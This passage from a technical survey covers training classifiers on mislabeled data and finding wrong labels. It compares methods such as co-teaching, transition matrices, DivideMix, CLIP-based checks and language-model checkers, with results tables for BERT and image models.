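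One method places a transition matrix after the output layer. The classifier predicts the true class, the matrix converts the prediction into probabilities for the noisy labels, and the loss compares these with the label in the dataset. Suppose the four-topic classifier gives a sports article 97% for sports and 1% for each other topic, but the article is wrongly labeled "business". Ordinary cross-entropy gives a loss of 4.61. With the matrix for 40% uniform noise, the label "business" has a probability of 0.6 × 1% + 0.133 × 99%, or 13.8%, and the loss is 1.98. The matrix therefore reduces the loss for a correct prediction when the label is wrong. Memorizing the wrong label would still cut the loss to 0.53, so training still favors memorization, but less strongly than without the matrix.

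Co-teaching trains two networks side by side. In every batch, each network selects the examples on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains only on those. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes this as filtering that avoids memorization during training. The engineer has to estimate the noise rate to decide how many examples to keep.

Label smoothing mixes each label with a uniform distribution. With four classes and a mixing weight of 20%, the target for the labelled class falls from 100% to 85%, and each other class gets 5%. Training then doesn't push the network to be more than 85% confident in any label, including the wrong ones.

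Robust losses reduce the influence of labels to which the network assigns low probability. The generalized cross-entropy loss, which TURN uses for its linear probe, multiplies an example's cross-entropy gradient by p^q, where p is the predicted probability of the labelled class. At q = 0.66, a label with a predicted probability of 1% has only about 5% of the gradient it would have under cross-entropy. At q = 1 the loss becomes 1 − p, and its sum over all k possible labels is always k − 1. Uniform noise then only rescales the average loss and adds a constant, so the best classifier stays the same. However, correct labels can also have low predicted probabilities. In a task with 100 classes, an untrained network gives every label a probability of about 1%, so all the labels have small gradients at first.

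DivideMix combines several of these ideas. It trains two networks, fits two bell curves to the losses, and treats the high-loss group as unlabelled. The networks assign new labels to those examples based on their predictions for several altered copies of each image, then train on both groups together. Early-learning regularization (ELR), from the 2020 paper by Liu, Razavian and colleagues described above, uses only one network. It adds a term to the loss that keeps predictions close to a running average of the network's earlier ones.

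### BERT with random and rule-made errors

Zhu and colleagues tested whether such methods improve BERT. They injected random errors into AG News (108,000 training articles) and the IMDB film reviews (21,246). For patterned errors, they used the keyword rules for Hausa and Yorùbá news titles, which had mislabelled 50.4% of 2,045 Hausa titles and 33.3% of 1,340 Yorùbá titles. They gave one method the exact transition matrix and co-teaching the exact noise rate, which an engineer would rarely have. Another version of the matrix method learned the matrix during training.

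The table shows test accuracy. All columns except "Clean labels" and "Trained to the end" use the weights that scored best on a noisy validation set (held-out examples with the same kind of errors).

| Data and noise | Clean labels | Trained to the end | Plain BERT | Co-teaching | True matrix | Learned matrix | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 40% uniform | 94.4 | 84.5 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
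| AG News, 70% uniform | 94.4 | 43.8 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 83.9 | 84.8 | 86.6 |
| AG News, 45% single-flip | 94.4 | 64.7 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
| IMDB, 45% flipped | 94.0 | 59.0 | 80.1 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Yorùbá, 33% rule-made | 74.5 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 61.3 | 65.4 |
| Hausa, 50% rule-made | 83.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 31.7 | 46.6 | 35.4 | 46.4 |

With uniform noise making 70% of the AG News training labels wrong, plain BERT still classified 85.5% of new articles correctly, about 9 points below its accuracy with clean labels. On Hausa, where labelling rules got 50% of the training labels wrong, it lost almost 37 points. Its accuracy on both Hausa and Yorùbá was slightly below the share of correct labels in the training set, so it did no better than the rules that had labelled its data.

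Early stopping also made no difference on Hausa, where BERT scored 47.0% whether training stopped at the best validation score or ran to the end. On AG News with 70% noise, early stopping raised the score by more than 40 points.

No method helped consistently. The largest gain was just under 4 points with random errors and 1.2 points with rule-made ones. The larger of these came from using the true noise matrix on AG News with 45% single-flip noise. In that setting the wrong label is almost as common as the right one, so knowing which class the errors go to helps a lot. Co-teaching gained 3.7 points on IMDB, but the standard deviation across five runs was about 4 points for both co-teaching and plain BERT.

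The learned matrix worked much better on an older network than on BERT. *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* (2019) introduced it for a convolutional text classifier, and Zhu and colleagues cite an improvement of 30% there. On BERT, it never beat plain fine-tuning by as much as half a point in the settings above, and on Hausa it scored almost 12 points lower.

The gap between AG News and Hausa reflects more than the difference between random and patterned errors. The Hausa data has about 2% as many training examples as AG News, and its errors are very uneven. Wrong labels dominate the class "Nigeria", and the rules often label politics articles "Nigeria". Even random errors in these proportions would violate the condition that the correct label must be the most common one.

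### Why the losses separate only for random errors

To explain the results, Zhu and colleagues recorded BERT's loss on every training label when early stopping took effect. On AG News with 70% uniform noise, the losses on correct and wrong labels barely overlapped. They measured the separation by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 50% means that the losses are no better than chance at distinguishing wrong labels from correct ones. With injected errors, plain BERT's AUC was well above 90%.

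The methods added little on AG News because stopping early already gives BERT most of the benefit. Co-teaching uses the loss to decide which labels to remove, but when training stops early, BERT has not yet fitted those labels. None of the methods raised the AUC.

The AUC was much lower with the keyword rules. BERT fitted correct and wrong labels at similar rates, probably because the words that triggered a rule also appear in the text. Once BERT has learned to associate the names of African capitals with the label "Africa", a match report from Nairobi wrongly labelled "Africa" has a low loss, while a correctly labelled article with less obvious cues can have a high one. Filtering by loss can then discard the correctly labelled article and keep the mislabelled one. This may explain why co-teaching collapsed on Hausa, though later experiments did not reproduce the collapse.

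In images, too, the result depends on where the pattern in the errors comes from. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, blurred, distorted or otherwise degraded images and had a pool of classifiers label them. A low-contrast photo of a dog might be labeled "cat", for example. Co-teaching and DivideMix failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not at similar noise rates when the errors came from imperfect raters like those Gu and colleagues simulated.

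### Stopping on a noisy validation set

Tänzer and colleagues used correctly labelled examples to decide when to stop training BERT, but an engineer with a noisy dataset may not have any. Zhu and colleagues used a noisy validation set, which works because random errors don't depend on the model's predictions. The earlier formula for uniform noise also applies to accuracy, so expected accuracy on the noisy labels peaks at the same point as true accuracy. But the peak becomes harder to detect as noise increases. With four classes, a 10-point fall in true accuracy lowers accuracy on the noisy labels by 4.7 points at 40% noise and by only 0.7 points at 70%, which random variation in a small validation set can hide.

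On AG News, Zhu and colleagues found that choosing the stopping point with noisy labels instead of clean ones changed test accuracy by an average of 0.1 points at 40% uniform noise, 0.6 at 60% and 2.0 at 70%. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) recommends using noisy labels to choose the stopping point for image classifiers, and reports that this also works when some classes have more label errors than others.

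The argument for validating on noisy labels fails when errors are patterned, because a model can raise its score by learning the errors. Still, on Hausa and Yorùbá, clean and noisy validation differed by only 1 to 2 points. Clean validation data helps choose when to stop only if the model is good at some point during training.

An engineer with few examples may prefer not to set any aside for validation. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes Label Wave, which counts how many training predictions change from one epoch to the next and stops training at the first local minimum of that count. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this produced better models than early stopping with 5% to 30% of the data held out for validation. These tests used random errors, so they give little reason to expect the same result when labelling rules produce the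 errors.

### More realistic errors in text

*Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023) tested other methods on the same Hausa and Yorùbá data. The best was CETA, which has two different classifiers share one BERT encoder and trains them only on examples where they agree. It reached 49.3% on Hausa and 68.1% on Yorùbá, gains of 2.3 and 3.3 points over plain BERT. Averaging the predictions of plain BERT, co-teaching and CETA gained 1.3 and 3.1 points. Co-teaching scored 48.1% on Hausa, compared with 31.7% previously, so the earlier low score probably came from the training settings.

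The gains from CETA may be smaller than they look. Agro and Aldarmaki apparently copied the noisy baselines from Zhu and colleagues' paper, since the figures match to the second decimal place, including the standard deviations. Their own runs used a higher learning rate. With clean Yorùbá labels, plain BERT scored 1.8 points higher under the new settings, about half of CETA's gain on that dataset.

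Agro and Aldarmaki also simulated human mistakes by using labels from crowdworkers who had disagreed. On TweetNLP, where the task is to label the parts of speech in tweets, a 30% rate of these errors cut BERT's accuracy from 91.0% to 73.0%. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the same rate cut it only from 85.0% to 82.0%. They suggest that many SNLI examples are ambiguous, so a "wrong" label may be defensible. Across three noise rates on each dataset, no method improved on plain BERT by as much as 1 point, and co-teaching and CETA always scored below it.

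*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) compares error types more cleanly by keeping the dataset and the noise rate fixed. Its dataset has 502,310 product titles from the Polish shopping site Allegro, in 5,692 categories. Sellers had put 15% of the products in the wrong category, and customers or staff had identified the right one. The researchers fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on the sellers' labels and on versions with 15% artificial errors. One of these versions flipped labels between the categories that a trained classifier most often confused. With clean labels, the model scored 74.9%.

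| Method | Uniform | Single-flip | Often-confused categories | Sellers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.0 | 71.9 | 70.8 | 63.7 |
| ELR | 72.2 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 63.7 |
| Generalized Jensen–Shannon loss | 73.3 | 71.7 | 70.6 | 63.6 |
| Co-teaching | 72.4 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 63.3 |
| Self-paced learning | 72.6 | 68.3 | 65.6 | 59.1 |

The sellers' errors lowered the score by 11 points, while artificial errors at the same rate lowered it by 3 to 4. Robust losses and ELR recovered about a third to half of the drop from some artificial errors but none of the drop from the sellers' errors. The test favoured these methods, because the researchers used the verified labels to tune them and trained every model for 10 epochs without early stopping.

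The researchers also tested the model on mislabelled products it had never seen. After training on uniform errors, it almost never predicted the wrong category on a product's label. It did so for up to 70% of these products when trained on the sellers' errors, so it had learned the pattern in those mistakes. For example, sellers often list all-season tyres under "summer tyres" and safety shoes under ordinary kinds of shoe.

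In many of these specialized categories, more than half of the products carried a wrong label, which rarely happened in the artificial versions. That leaves two explanations for the extra damage: the errors depend on the individual product, or they concentrate in certain categories. Random errors with the sellers' exact transition matrix would distinguish between them, but the comparison does not include such a version. (The experiments on GPT-4-family models described below also compare error patterns at equal accuracy.)

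Self-paced learning did worst. It drops the highest-loss examples from each batch, and Rączkowska and colleagues suspect that this removes examples of rare categories. Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT needs dozens of examples to learn a class, which supports this explanation.

### Giving the simple methods a better start

The experiments on text couldn't show why older methods had seemed so valuable, because BERT was pretrained in every case. Ghosh and Lan studied this question with images, where DivideMix had clearly beaten robust losses on noisy datasets. They asked whether robust losses did badly because of the wrong labels themselves or because a network learning from so few correct labels never developed good features.

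They pretrained a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR images with SimCLR, which uses no labels, then fine-tuned all its weights with different losses. The table compares test accuracy under uniform noise with published results for networks trained from scratch. Some of the randomly replaced labels stay correct by chance, so a network can still learn from CIFAR-10 at a nominal noise rate of 90%.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 50% | CIFAR-100, 80% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
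|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, from scratch | 79.4 | 62.9 | 42.7 | 46.7 | 19.9 | 10.1 |
| DivideMix, from scratch | 94.6 | 93.2 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 60.2 | 31.5 |
| Cross-entropy, pretrained | 92.0 | 88.8 | 82.9 | 67.9 | 59.8 | 52.1 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, pretrained | 92.9 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 70.1 | 63.3 | 55.9 |

At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix's lead over cross-entropy training shrank from 30 points to 4 when cross-entropy training started from pretrained features. On CIFAR-100, the lead shrank from 40 points to less than 1. At 90% noise, cross-entropy with pretrained features beat DivideMix on both datasets. Most of DivideMix's apparent advantage under heavy random noise therefore came from learning better features from the images whose labels it discarded.

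The comparison partly favours the pretrained networks, because DivideMix used a smaller ResNet-18 and did not start from SimCLR features. The two approaches can also be combined. Szczecina and colleagues describe earlier work in which pretraining helped methods that use loss to separate clean labels from noisy ones, because a network trained from scratch may start memorizing the noisy labels before the separation begins.

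When images were mislabeled as a similar class, pretrained networks scored lower than networks trained from scratch with methods for handling label noise. With 40% of such errors on CIFAR-100, pretrained networks scored 54.3% with cross-entropy and 59.3% with the generalized loss, while networks trained from scratch scored 70.8% with a transition matrix and 73.7% with ELR. This agrees with the single-flip result on AG News. Good features place similar images together, but when 40% of a group carries the same wrong label, training still has to keep the network from learning that label.

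On Clothing1M, which has real label errors from shopping sites, SimCLR pretraining raised the accuracy of cross-entropy training from 68.9% to 73.3%, while DivideMix with ImageNet weights reached 74.8%. The three losses compared after SimCLR all scored between 73.3% and 73.4%, so the choice among them hardly mattered. *A Framework using Contrastive Learning for Classification with Noisy Labels* (2021) similarly found that, with tuned settings, plain cross-entropy was competitive after contrastive pretraining, while sample selection and guessed labels added less accuracy and more complexity.

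BERT already has features of this kind, so extra pretraining helps less with text. *Task-Adaptive Pre-Training for Boosting Learning With Noisy Labels* (2022) continued BERT's pretraining on each task's unlabelled texts before fine-tuning. With label smoothing, this gained 0.6 points on AG News at 70% noise and 0.5 points on Hausa.

### Recent results with language-model labels

Many wrong labels now come from large language models that engineers use in place of human annotators. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on labels from these models and used equally noisy validation data to decide when to stop training. One of their datasets was SemEval, where the task is to name the relation between two things in a sentence. It has nine classes and only 1,749 training sentences.

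The paper that introduced SiDyP compares it and another newer method, DyGen, with co-teaching. DyGen uses changes in an example's features during fine-tuning to estimate whether its label is wrong. SiDyP collects candidate labels from texts with similar features. It then trains a diffusion model, a network that refines random noise step by step, to predict the true label from the text and its noisy label.

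| Source of SemEval labels | Accuracy of the labels | Plain BERT | Co-teaching | DyGen | SiDyP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform errors | 50.0 | 65.1 | 70.3 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| Simulated errors that depend on the text | 50.0 | 59.8 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 47.5 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| Majority vote of 164 expert-written rules | 82.5 | 84.1 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 85.9 |

Co-teaching gained 5 points with uniform errors, more than in any of the earlier BERT experiments. The small dataset may explain this, because it gives plain BERT fewer correct labels per class to learn from. Co-teaching gained only 1 point with Llama's labels and lost 5 with labels from expert-written rules.

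SiDyP gained almost 13 points with Llama's labels, so patterned errors can sometimes be corrected. Comparing each label with those of similar texts can reveal a mistake that the model has already fitted, if most of the similar texts are labeled correctly. When a rule mislabels the whole group, the comparison can't reveal the mistake, which may be why SiDyP gained less than 2 points on the rule-made labels. SiDyP also gained less with Llama's labels on other tasks, adding 4 points on TREC's questions and 1.5 on a set of newsgroup posts in 20 topics. On the newsgroup posts, Llama by itself classified the test texts more accurately (74.0%) than BERT did after training with SiDyP (72.7%).

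Comparable tests on larger language models are scarce. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* measures the damage from noise in models with up to 7 billion weights but does not test any way to reduce it. DeLoRA, described above, did well with Llama-3.1-8B, but part of its improvement came from new labels supplied by GPT-4o.

### When the extra computation pays

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the best recent comparison for image classifiers in *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16, for 15 epochs and measured accuracy at the end. Their own method, IDO, needs only one network and estimates which labels are wrong by counting how often the network's prediction has disagreed with each label. The table shows results on CIFAR-100, including the version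 with about 40% human errors.

| Network and method | 60% uniform | 40% to similar classes | 40% dependent on the image | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 41.1 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-50, ELR | 73.9 | 75.6 | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50, DivideMix | 80.7 | 66.6 | 81.3 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-50, IDO | 81.4 | 78.2 | 83.8 | 73.6 |
| ViT-B/16, ELR | 89.7 | 84.6 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
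| ViT-B/16, IDO | 91.5 | 89.7 | 92.3 | 81.4 |

The gains over cross-entropy are large, even with human errors, but the cross-entropy baseline kept training after its peak. Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 at the same rate of uniform noise and reported 66.1%, compared with 41.1% for that baseline. Against their result, DivideMix's advantage falls from 40 points to about 15. For ViT-B/16, they reported 88.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, only 1 point below ELR and 3 below IDO. These comparisons use figures from two studies with different settings, but they suggest that special methods add little under uniform noise when the pretrained network is strong and training stops at a good point.

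Upgrading the network can also help more than upgrading the method. ViT-B/16 trained with ELR, which adds one term to the loss, beat ResNet-50 trained with any of the methods in all four columns.

DivideMix becomes hard to justify on the larger network. With image-dependent errors, it took 1,596 seconds per epoch on ViT-B/16 and used 31.8 GB of memory, compared with 458 seconds and 14.8 GB for IDO. Training for 15 epochs therefore takes almost 7 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the result was 89.5%, about 2 points below ELR. According to *FNBench* (2025), a benchmark for training spread over many devices, DivideMix needs more computation because it doubles the forward and backward passes, as co-teaching does, and also processes several altered copies of each image. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025), one DivideMix run took 54 hours on a set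 of web images and 24 hours on a set of food photographs.

A shorter run of DivideMix can keep most of its benefit. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 25% errors concentrated on high-loss images, a pattern that suits DivideMix because it discards high-loss labels. It reached 84.8% accuracy in 6,677 seconds and 83.7% when limited to 1,425 seconds.

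In text, co-teaching doubled BERT's training time on AG News from 2.5 to 5 hours without improving accuracy in any of the uniform-noise settings above. Label smoothing is a reasonable default because it took no extra time and its accuracy was at most about half a point below plain BERT's in those settings. A transition matrix also adds little training time and is worth trying when annotators mostly confuse particular pairs of classes, if the engineer can estimate the matrix from a verified sample.

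Choosing the settings for these methods takes additional work. Zhang and colleagues found that ELR scored 75.9% at 60% uniform noise when its extra term had a weight of 5, but 46.4% at a weight of 7 and 1.0%, no better than guessing, at 10. DivideMix fell from 81.1% to 29.8% when the threshold for accepting a label rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The best settings for pretrained networks also differed from those recommended for training from scratch. An engineer can compare settings on noisy validation data if the errors are random. If the errors are patterned, the setting that scores best on those data may be the one that best reproduces the mistakes, so even a few hundred verified labels are more useful than another training method.

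## Finding and correcting wrong labels with pretrained models

An engineer can find and correct wrong labels instead of training a model to tolerate them. Checking every label by hand is usually too expensive, so the aim is a short list of suspicious ones. Pretrained models can help produce this list because they often classify an example correctly even when its label is wrong.

### Three signals

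One signal is the loss on held-out examples. The engineer fine-tunes a model on part of the data, calculates its loss on the rest and sorts those examples from highest loss to lowest to put the most suspicious labels first. To cover a whole dataset, the engineer can split it into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four. The k-means detector of Tänzer and colleagues instead uses the loss on the training examples, so it must run before the model memorizes them. A model can't memorize the label of an example it wasn't trained on, but it can learn a pattern in the errors, as BERT did with the keyword rules, and then give a low loss to held-out examples with the same errors.

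Another signal, which needs no fine-tuning, is the labels of similar examples. A frozen pretrained network turns every example into features, and the engineer looks up the labels of the k examples with the most similar features. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) calls this method SimiFeat and describes two versions. One flags a label if most neighbours disagree with it. The other scores the label by the cosine similarity between the neighbours' label counts and a vector with 1 for that label and 0 elsewhere. If seven of an article's ten neighbours have the label "sports", two "business" and one "world", the label "sports" scores 7/√54, or 0.95, and "business" scores 0.27. In *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), the scoring version consistently beat the voting version, and it did best under uniform noise.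 Both versions depend heavily on the choice of features and, like SiDyP, miss errors that a whole group of similar examples shares.

A vision-language model such as CLIP can help find wrong labels in an image dataset without being trained on it. CLIP learned from captioned images, so it can classify an image by choosing the class description, such as "a photo of a dog", that best matches it. If this zero-shot prediction differs from the label, the label may be wrong. Errors in the labels can't affect the prediction, even if they follow a pattern, but CLIP makes mistakes of its own.

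### How many flags are real errors

Most labels in most datasets are correct, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false flags. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong labels (its recall) and 5% of the correct ones (its false-alarm rate). It flags 450 wrong labels and 475 correct ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are real errors, is only 49%. If 40% of the labels were wrong, the same detector would have a precision of 92%. High precision on a very noisy benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance on a cleaner dataset.

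What the engineer should do with the 925 flagged examples depends on this precision. In a two-class task, where the only possible replacement for a wrong label is the right one, the options give these results:

| Action | Examples left | Wrong labels left | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% |
| Flip every flagged label | 10,000 | 525 | 5.3% |
| Drop every flagged example | 9,075 | 50 | 0.6% |
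| Have a person correct the flagged labels | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

Flipping makes the data slightly worse, because it corrects 450 labels and spoils 475. More generally, automatic relabelling reduces the number of errors only if

p · a > 1 − p,

where p is the precision and a is the share of wrong labels that get the right replacement. If a is 1, the precision must exceed 50%. If a is 0.8, it must exceed 56%.

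Dropping flagged examples lowers the noise rate if the flags' precision is higher than the original noise rate. This is reasonable for a large training set, provided the false alarms don't fall mainly on a few classes. A person should check the flags if their precision is uncertain or the class is rare. Test data also need human review, because a wrong correction affects every later model comparison that uses them.

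*Adjudicator* (2025) illustrates the base-rate problem. It used a language model to check 1,000 product titles from AlleNoise, the online-shop dataset described above, in a sample chosen so that half the labels were wrong. Precision was 66% and recall was 38%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 20%. In the full dataset, where 15% of the labels are wrong, precision would fall to about 26%. Adding a knowledge graph, a database of related concepts, raised precision to 100% and recall to 98% on the same balanced sample.

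A quick first filter can make a slower check more precise by raising the share of wrong labels it examines. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) had two recent vision-language models check ImageNet labels and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On random images, 11% of which had wrong labels, 68% of the rejected labels were in fact wrong. On images that other classifiers had already failed, about half the labels were wrong, and this precision rose to 86%. It rose even though both models rejected correct labels about four times as often on these images (11% instead of 2.7%), because a much larger share of the labels were wrong.

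### Ranking text labels by held-out loss

In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) tested the simplest version of the loss method. They fine-tuned DeBERTa and ranked held-out texts by the model's loss on them. They got their best results by averaging the predictions of three models trained with different settings.

To get realistic errors with known answers, they reused the disagreements of human annotators in three ways:

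- Dissenting label: replace the final label of randomly chosen examples with one that an individual annotator gave.
- Dissenting worker: choose an annotator at random, use all of that person's labels that differ from the final ones, and repeat until the noise rate is high enough.
- Crowd majority: use the crowd's most common answer wherever it differs from the experts' label.

They also looked for existing errors in film and product reviews, and asked five crowdworkers to check each flagged review. A label counted as wrong unless at least three agreed with it. The table compares the three-model average with confident learning, an older method that adjusts a classifier's probabilities using an estimate of which classes annotators confuse. For the four datasets with known errors, the number of texts checked equals the number of errors, and for the reviews it equals the number that confident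 learning flagged.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Precision, confident learning | Precision, three-model average | Errors found after checking twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Already present | 41% | 69% | – |
| Amazon reviews | Already present | 51% | 66% | – |
| Recon legal documents | Non-experts' labels | 31% | 38% | 69% |
| TweetNLP | 5% human errors | 36% | 66% | 88% |
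| SNLI | 5% human errors | 18% | 46% | 68% |
| TweetNLP | 20% crowd-majority errors | 44% | 48% | 65% |

Most of the gain came from the pretrained model, since the older method used simpler classifiers and adding it to DeBERTa's predictions changed little. On TweetNLP with 5% human errors, checking labels in ranked order found wrong ones about 13 times as often as checking at random. With crowd-majority errors, it found them only a little more than twice as often. Uniform errors had distinctively high losses, while the losses of human errors overlapped much more with those of correct labels.

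Some apparent label errors in film reviews were ambiguous cases. Workers rejected the labels of 541 reviews that confident learning had flagged, but for 358 of them, no three workers agreed on a replacement. Those 358 reviews need a decision about the labelling rules more than a correction.

Chong and colleagues then corrected the highest-ranked labels in the validation and test data. On IMDB with 5% added errors, this raised measured accuracy from 90.1% to 95.1%. True accuracy also rose, from 94.2% to 95.1%, because the cleaner validation data led the team to choose a better model. On TweetNLP with crowd-majority errors, measured accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 88.5%, although true accuracy was 82.0%. The model had learned the crowd's mistakes from the training data, so it had a low loss on many of the same mistakes in the test data.

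### Checking image labels with CLIP

The plain CLIP check accepts a label only if it matches the zero-shot prediction. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors*, compared this check with their method, DeFT, and with accepting the examples with the lowest loss during training. They gave the low-loss method the true noise rate. In the table, the first figure is the share of accepted labels that were correct, and the second is the share of all correct labels that the method accepted. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species.

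| Dataset and noise | Plain CLIP check | Low loss | DeFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 99.6 / 63.9 | 95.7 / 94.5 | 98.8 / 97.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% dependent on the image | 99.8 / 63.7 | 90.3 / 89.9 | 94.1 / 95.3 |
| CUB-200, 60% uniform | 99.5 / 53.0 | 84.1 / 82.0 | 93.9 / 96.4 |
| CUB-200, 40% dependent on the image | 99.7 / 53.7 | 94.0 / 94.0 | 96.0 / 97.1 |

Almost every label that the plain check accepts is correct, but it rejects more than a third of the correct labels on CIFAR-100 and almost half on CUB-200. The results imply that at 20% uniform noise on CIFAR-100, only about 41% of the labels it rejected were wrong, compared with 92% for DeFT.

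DeFT replaces the fixed comparison with two learned prompts per class, one positive and one negative, each made of trainable vectors followed by the class name. It accepts a label if the image is more similar to the labelled class's positive prompt than to its negative one, so the negative prompt acts as a threshold that adapts to each image. To train the prompts, DeFT also pairs each image with another class, chosen at random, as an example of a wrong label. At the same time, it adapts the image encoder using a small number of extra weights. It then fully fine-tunes a model on the accepted examples. On CUB-200 with 60% uniform noise, this raised the best test accuracy from 55.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 73.1%. The gains were smaller with real errors, from 72.4% to 79.0% on CIFAR-100 with human labels and from 69.8% to 72.4% on Clothing1M.

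DeFT learns its prompts from noisy labels, so it relies on the robustness of prompt tuning described above. Wu and colleagues measured how much the fixed parts of CLIP contribute to this robustness by training different parts on 16 images per class. On photographs of pets, making half the labels wrong cut the accuracy of ordinary prompt tuning from 87.9% to 73.1%. When they also trained the vectors for the class names, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 50.5%, and when they trained the whole text encoder instead of the prompt, it fell from 84.4% to 41.2%. Labels naming the wrong class that CLIP favoured most did more harm than random wrong labels, lowering the accuracy of prompt tuning to 66.6%.

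Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2024), in *CLIPCleaner*, kept CLIP entirely separate from the classifier they were training. A model that selects its own training examples can reinforce its early mistakes, which they call self-confirmation bias. They used a language model to write more detailed descriptions of each class, such as an animal's colour or habitat, and accepted a label only if it passed two tests based on CLIP's probabilities. A smaller network then trained on the accepted examples. As it improved, it treated the rejected examples in three ways:

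- If it confidently predicted the original label, the example returned to the training set.
- If it predicted another class with a confidence above a second, usually higher threshold, the example returned with that class as its label.
- Otherwise, the example stayed out.

The best threshold for relabelling depended on the noise rate. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 improved accuracy from 76.5% to 77.1%. With 90% noise, the same change reduced accuracy from 62.9% to 59.2%. This fits the base-rate calculation, because at 90% noise nearly every rejected label is wrong and a high threshold excludes useful examples.

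On CIFAR-10 with 40% image-dependent label errors, training only on the accepted examples raised accuracy from 75.3% to 88.3%. But CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was already 90.0%, so the gain may come largely from passing CLIP's existing ability to a smaller network. On Clothing1M, where CLIP scored only 39.7%, the full method reached 73.4%, below the 74.8% that Feng and colleagues list for DivideMix.

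### Language models as checkers

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, averaged the predictions of four language models, each with four prompts, to judge whether a text was consistent with a source. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets. Two experts reviewed every example where the models' averaged prediction differed from the label, without seeing the prediction or the label.

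| Dataset | Flagged by the models | Wrong labels | Flags that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Flipping every flagged label in PAWS would have raised its noise rate from 6.2% to 16.3%. Flipping only the labels that the models flag with high confidence helps to avoid this, since more than two thirds of the flags above 95% confidence were real errors. Nahum and colleagues also used confident flags to clean training data, which improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%. Flipping labels worked better than dropping examples when the flags were confident, but worse when the examples were chosen at random, as expected from the calculation above.

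The experts didn't check labels that the models agreed with, so the true error rates could be higher. Recall can be low even when flags are useful. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its model-based signals with expert reviews of 373 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The reviewers had found nine flawed questions, and the signals caught two to four of them.

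When newer models disagree with a benchmark, they can be right almost every time. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed 152 apparent failures on three public physics benchmarks and attributed only four to the models. Many of the others came from faulty grading programs, not wrong reference answers. On UGPhysics, though, errors in the benchmark caused 18 of the 22 apparent failures.

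Comparing stronger and weaker models can also expose wrong labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, flag a label when more capable models are less likely to agree with it. Of the 200 most strongly flagged labels from seven benchmarks, 95% were wrong. However, GPT-5.4 compiled the reference labels for this test from other models' answers, so mistakes the models share could inflate the figure.

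### Repeated mistakes and lost examples

The main objection to automatic cleaning is that a model will replace the annotators' mistakes with its own and discard unusual examples that are correctly labeled. For example, the plain CLIP check rejects almost half of the correct labels in CUB-200, which has many similar species that CLIP confuses. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious selection also misses hard examples with correct labels.

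A label can be correct even when every classifier disagrees with it. Guo examined 1,892 ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear human verdict, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, and most of the rest were correctly labelled images of a single object. Dropping all the images would remove many of the examples a classifier could learn most from. Vision-language models can also miss errors on unusual images. In a sample from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong, a human annotator found 14 wrong labels, of which two vision-language models together detected only one.

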